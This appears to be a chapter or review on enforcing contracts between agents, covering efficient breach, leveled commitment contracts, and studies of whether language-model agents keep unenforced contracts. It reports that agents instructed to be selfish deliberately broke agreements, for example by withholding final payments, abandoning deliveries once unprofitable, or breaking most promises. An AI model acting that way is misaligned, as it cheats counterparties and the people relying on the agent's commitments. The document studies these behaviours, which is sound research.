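A penalty based on harm, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend, allows breaches that raise the total reward. It can also make a contract more worth signing. Suppose that in one round out of five, an outside offer raises an agent's temptation g in the prisoner's dilemma from 1 to 4, while its cooperation is still worth 2 to its partner. If both agents always comply, each gains 2 from its partner's cooperation and gives up 1.6 on average, so the contract is worth 0.4 to each. If an agent can breach by paying its partner 2, it takes the outside offer whenever one arrives and otherwise cooperates, and the contract is worth 0.8 to each.

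Sandholm and Lesser designed contracts of this kind for software agents in the 1990s and analysed them in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001). Each contract sets a price and the penalty each party would pay to withdraw. A party that receives a better offer may pay its penalty and leave without proving that the offer exists. Software agents may face too many possible events for a conventional contract to list every one that would release a party, and one agent often cannot see what has happened to the other.

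Sandholm and Lesser showed that the option to withdraw can benefit both parties and make agreement possible when no fully binding contract would be acceptable. If the outside offer in the example raised g to 7 instead of 4, a binding contract would leave each agent 0.2 worse off than no contract, so neither would sign it. With a withdrawal penalty of 2, the contract would still be worth 0.8 to each.

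Agents may stay in a contract they should leave, because each would prefer the other to withdraw first. Suppose both must decide at the same time, the penalty for withdrawing is 2, and the penalties cancel if both withdraw. One agent has an outside offer worth 3 more than staying in the contract. If its partner stays, the agent gains 1 by withdrawing and nothing by staying. If its partner withdraws, the agent gains 3 by withdrawing too, but 5 by staying, because it collects the penalty and can still take the offer. So it stays if it thinks its partner is more than one third likely to withdraw, and sometimes both agents remain in a contract that both want to leave. Sandholm and Lesser took this behaviour into account and found that the option to withdraw could still benefit both sides.

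Only payoffs matter here, so reward-maximising learners could benefit in the same way, provided they encounter enough outside offers to learn which ones are worth the penalty. A mask that makes breach impossible would remove that option.

An unreliable enforcer can provide the option by accident. In the example with g = 4, a penalty of 5 with perfect enforcement makes the agents refuse every outside offer. If the enforcer acts only 60% of the time, the expected penalty is 3, so the agents accept the offers and comply in all other rounds. The contract is then worth twice as much to them. Unreliable enforcement helps here because the penalty was too high. A perfect enforcer with a penalty of 3 would do equally well without leaving the compensation to chance.

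## Do language-model agents keep contracts that nobody enforces?

A language-model agent has already been trained on text, and then to follow instructions, before a contract game begins. In most studies the model does not change during the game. The agent reads the rules, its goal and the history so far, and reasons in words about its next move. It therefore has no early phase of random play in which signing looks like a mistake, and if the rules state a penalty, it doesn't need hundreds of breaches to learn its size.

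Language-model agents sign contracts readily. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models negotiated 162 times and reached a contract 159 times. In tests by Wyse and colleagues, models accepted 86% of contracts on average. Hughes and colleagues had to force their learners to sign, but language models rarely need this, so the open question is whether they keep the contracts they sign.

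Language-model agents also receive their goal in words, and in all the studies below they were told to pursue their own payoff. Wyse and colleagues used the bluntest wording, "You are a selfish agent who only cares about your own score." The results therefore describe agents working for a self-interested client, and other instructions can change the results considerably.

### A catering contract without an enforcer

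Sajja and colleagues' test suite, ContractSim, centres on an 11-week contract between a caterer and a customer. In odd weeks the customer pays, and in even weeks the caterer buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup. In most versions ingredient prices vary, part of an ingredient order may not arrive, and stock may spoil. Only the caterer sees any of this. After signing, the two cannot talk, renegotiate or get refunds.

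There is no outside penalty if the customer pays less than it owes or the caterer delivers less than it promised, so p is zero. The only sanction is that the other party may stop performing too, which every contract in the performance tests expressly allows.

This sanction weakens as the contract nears its end. One test contract is for five equal deliveries for $180, with payments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. By the second payment, the caterer has received $130 and made one delivery. The other four deliveries would bring in $50, but their ingredients would cost about $96 at average prices and $64 at the lowest possible prices. A caterer interested only in profit would stop there. The customer owes the last $6 after the last delivery, when the caterer has nothing left to withhold.

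Sajja and colleagues calculated three standards of behaviour to compare the models with:

- The complier earns as much as it can while keeping the contract with a probability of at least 95%, if the contract makes that possible.
- The exploiter takes advantage of a complier. As a caterer it delivers nothing, and as a customer it pays nothing.
- The conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other party break it, then stops performing.

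They then ran 4,860 games on 180 contracts, with Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and caterers. The models played against these calculated strategies rather than each other, so a model's partner never behaved erratically. Each game began with a fresh copy of the model. The researchers generated the contracts by computer, so the models played under contracts they had supposedly agreed to but had not negotiated.

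### How often the models breached

The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games against a conditional complier, which never breaches first on purpose. The rate varied by model and role, and was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer. It typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the food. It complied in 83% of its turns, which is consistent with skipping one payment in six.

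This earned GPT-5.6 Sol 366 on average, compared with 344 for a conditional complier in the same role. Without a contract a customer ends up with 200, so the contract was worth 166 to GPT-5.6 Sol and 144 to a conditional complier. The extra 22 came largely from the caterer. Because the caterer had already delivered, withholding the payment reduced the caterer's share of the cooperative gain but hardly affected the total. The total would fall later if caterers learned to expect this and insisted on earlier payment, which would increase their own temptation to stop delivering.

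As caterers, the models breached less often.

| Caterer | Games in which it breached first | Average profit | Profit without gains made in weeks of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 53.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 54.7 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 40.7 | 39.5 |
| Conditional complier | 3% | 49.0 | 49.0 |

Two of the models earned more than the conditional complier, but only because of their breaches. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. It then stopped, reasoning that forfeiting those payments would be cheaper than delivering.

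Not every breach was a choice of this kind. In what they call a preliminary analysis, Sajja and colleagues used a language model to help classify the agents' reasoning. The analysis rated 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of caterers'. A caterer can fail to deliver because it runs out of tomatoes, whereas a customer only has to send a fixed sum. The models also passed up some profitable breaches. In the $180 contract, a caterer that cared only about profit would always stop early, yet across all contracts the models delivered as promised in most games.

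#### Easier contracts

Breaches were about as common in contracts that a careful caterer had a 95% chance of fulfilling as in those where the chance was 55%. Clauses that allowed the caterer to substitute dishes, make up a shortfall later or accept a lower payment did not reduce breaches either. This suggests that the models did not breach because the terms were too demanding.

For customers this is unsurprising, because the difficulty of delivery doesn't affect how easily they can pay. For caterers the comparison is weaker, because the "difficult" contracts were probably quite feasible. The main experiments used a single random seed for prices, losses and spoilage, and the conditional complier fell short in only 3% of its games, far fewer than the stated probabilities would suggest. This supports the view that circumstances rarely forced the models to breach, but doesn't show how they would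 behave if contracts were truly hard to fulfil.

#### Partners who breach first

The models were better at protecting themselves. When the other party broke the contract, they broke it too in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. As a caterer whose customer never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing because it never bought any ingredients, while Claude Opus 5 lost 19.6 on average before it gave up. A party that breaches early can therefore expect these models to retaliate, as in a relational contract, but the threat has no force once the work is done.

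### Telling the models to comply

Sajja and colleagues then repeated the games with an extra instruction. In one version, they told the model to "avoid unilaterally violating the contract" and to plan ahead so that nothing would force it to. In another, they began with "You are in a repeated game" and warned that a breach "may result in you losing out" on later deals with the other party.

With these instructions, the models breached in only 2.8% to 13.1% of games. Advising them to plan ahead and consider several possible outcomes had no significant effect.

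Neither instruction changed the game. A model that breached faced no penalty and lost no later contract. The second instruction only describes an incentive, so the experiment shows how models respond to that description. If a model believed it, it had good reason to make the last payment. On the averages above, a customer gains 22 by withholding that payment, while another contract of the same kind would be worth 144, so a 16% chance of losing one such contract would be enough to make paying worthwhile. But the direct prohibition, which offered no incentive, was also among the most effective instructions. The models may therefore have been obeying what they took to be their client's wishes rather than calculating gains, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

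Compliance reduced the models' payoffs. With both the prohibition and the talk of incentives, customers' payoffs fell towards that of the conditional complier. Gemini 3.6 Flash's payoff as a customer stayed higher, but only because it kept breaching. Caterers' payoffs were well below that of the conditional complier, probably because a caterer that always delivers must buy ingredients skilfully under uncertainty, which the calculated strategy does better.

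An agent's instructions are a poor substitute for an enforcer between strangers, because the client who writes them also profits from a breach, and the other party normally cannot read them.

Sajja and colleagues prove that, even without an enforcer, an agent able to bind itself to a plan would plan to comply, provided that the other party can see the plan before signing and would refuse to be exploited. They acknowledge that this does not rule out small breaches. For example, a caterer that expected to earn 49 would sign even if it knew that the customer would withhold 22, because it would still make 27.

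Further tests kept the same underlying numbers but replaced the catering firm with either a hotel cleaning service or a company that hosts AI models. Breaches remained substantial in both settings, so the results do not depend on the catering scenario.

### Promises and programmed contracts

ContractSim shows what happens without enforcement, but not how much difference an enforcer would make. Wyse and colleagues compared play with and without an enforcer in CT-Bench, a board game in which two players each try to reach the opposite corner. Each step uses up a chip of the same color as the square, red or blue, but one player starts with only red chips and the other with only blue. A player that reaches the corner gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

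In the main version, each player can promise to use one of its chips for a later step by the other, and players cannot swap chips directly. A player may refuse when the time comes. Refusing saves it one chip, so the temptation g is 5 points, but the partner may lose its entire score.

Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. On average they broke 32% of their promises, but Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen3-30B broke 94%, although both had the same instruction to be selfish. These breach rates are not directly comparable with those in ContractSim, which used newer models and a different game.

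Players could also negotiate a contract before the first move. In the programmed version, they agreed which squares each would supply chips for, a language model turned the agreement into a structured record, and both players confirmed it. A program then transferred the chips. If a player could not supply a chip it owed, its score dropped to zero immediately.

On boards where each player needed the other, both reached their goals in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with a programmed one. The benefit depended heavily on how trustworthy the players already were. Wyse and colleagues report average scores on these boards for three of the models. Each player can score up to 70 if both take the shortest route.

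| Model, playing against a copy of itself | Promises broken without a contract, all boards | Score without a contract | Score with a programmed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 60.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 5.8 | 50.0 |

Haiku 4.5 already achieved the best possible result without a contract and did slightly worse with one. Qwen3-30B achieved almost nothing until a program took over the decision to perform the contract.

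Enforcement also protected a fairly reliable model from an unreliable one. Without enforcement, when Qwen3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen3-30B scored 51.5 on average and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. With a programmed contract, GPT-4.1's score rose to 48.5, and Qwen3-30B's also rose, to 65.2.

A third kind of contract enforced payments but not promises. Each player agreed to pay the other up to 20 points if it reached its own goal, which gave the other a reason to help. A player due 10 points if its partner finished would gain by giving up a 5-point chip that the partner needed. The share of broken promises fell only from 32% to 30%. These payments reduced broken promises much less than transferring the chips automatically did, which suggests that these models did not weigh their incentives very closely.

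### A language model as the enforcer

A program can enforce only terms written in a form it can process, so Wyse and colleagues also tested a contract left in ordinary language. Whenever a player wanted to move, another language model, Qwen3-235B, read the entire negotiation and judged whether the agreement covered that move. If it did, the other player's chip was transferred automatically.

With the natural-language contract, both players finished in only 46% of games on the boards where they needed each other, fewer than with no contract. Wyse and colleagues attribute this to the players rather than the judge. Contracts of both kinds covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed help with two, so the players had to arrange the rest through promises. They proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game and accepted 1.4 with a programmed contract, but proposed only 1.4 and accepted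 0.7 with the natural-language contract. When a model declined to trade under the natural-language contract, it cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under programmed contracts. The players apparently assumed that the contract covered all the help they needed.

Haiku 4.5, which needed no contract, had the largest drop of the three models in the table, from 70.0 to 39.1. Qwen3-30B still rose from 5.8 to 42.5, so even a contract that discouraged trade was much better than promises that were almost never kept.

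The researchers reviewed the 1,155 moves the judge had approved and found three errors. Each time, the judge had confused a square in the agreement with a nearby one and made a player pay for a step that player had never promised to cover. These errors resemble wrongful penalties. They make up 0.26% of approvals, but q is the share of uncovered moves that the judge approved, so calculating it would also require a count of the moves the judge correctly refused.

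The review also leaves out moves that the judge wrongly refused, which would count as missed breaches and lower p. Such refusals could have stranded players and reduced the number that finished, but some indirect evidence suggests they did not. In another version of the game, where players swapped chips immediately, they made an average of 2.60 moves under natural-language contracts and 2.58 under programmed ones. If the judge had often refused valid claims, the gap should have been larger.

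When a model only has to write down the terms, the parties can catch its mistakes before they sign. ContractSim used Gemini 3.6 Flash to translate all 159 agreements into prices, quantities and dates, and a manual check found no errors. But the negotiators were told to state all these terms explicitly, and the model did not have to decide whether anyone had breached. In CT-Bench, the judge had to compare a proposed move with a list of squares. Neither task resembles a dispute over whether work was good enough, where an enforcer has to interpret vague terms and conflicting evidence.

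### Contracts compared with other arrangements

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared enforced contracts with several other ways to get selfish language models to cooperate in four social dilemmas. One is the prisoner's dilemma used here, with 3 added to every payoff. The study tested six model versions from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, matched in every combination.

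In the contract condition, each model proposed a set of payments that depended on the players' actions. The models voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if every player accepted it. Enforcement was then automatic. The alternatives were:

- Repetition, in which the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round.
- Reputation, in which partners changed every round but could see each other's recent record. A fuller version also showed how those earlier partners had behaved.
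- Mediation, in which players could let a mediator choose for them. The mediator followed a published plan that depended on who else had delegated.

The table gives the models' average payoff on a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models have spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not calculated |
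| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts ranked first, although their lead over mediation was not much larger than the uncertainty in the averages. Two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the mediator even when delegating would have helped them. The right action was easier to identify once they had a contract.

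The last column comes from a calculation in which models with higher payoffs become more common, as they might if users switched to the agents that earned the most. Nobody retrained the models. The calculation favours contracts, mediation and repetition because the models that failed to cooperate under them earned less and so became less common.

Repetition is the closest of these to a relational contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, it should support cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least 0.5, and here the chance was 0.8. But across the four games, a varied population achieved only 59% of the possible gain with repetition. Guaranteed enforcement helped this population more than the threat of retaliation did, mainly because some members reciprocated poorly.

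The equilibrium theory of contracts guarantees an efficient total payoff but not an equal split, and the models' payoffs were unequal. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have earned under universal cooperation, partly at the others' expense, while GPT-4o earned 45%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did, and better in some cases. In the trust game, where one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return, only 50% to 67% of most models' proposals did this.

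Enforcement was certain in these tests, so a contract could pass with a payment barely larger than the gain from defecting. The tests therefore do not show how much enforcement error the contracts could tolerate.

### Enforcement between none and full

None of these three studies tests an enforcement probability strictly between zero and one. In ContractSim, this probability is always zero. ContractSim warns that a breach "may" lose future business, but it doesn't state how likely that is, and the loss never happens. CT-Bench compares promises that nobody enforces with contracts that a program always carries out, and Tewolde and colleagues compare no contract with a fully enforced one.

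The language-model judge in CT-Bench comes closest to an imperfect enforcer, but its errors were accidental and apparently rare, and the researchers did not vary them. Wyse and colleagues list different levels of enforcement, penalties for breach and the cost of forming contracts as questions for future work. These studies therefore cover the two ends of the enforcement scale, but do not show whether language models would switch from breach to compliance near pθ = g, as risk-neutral agents should.
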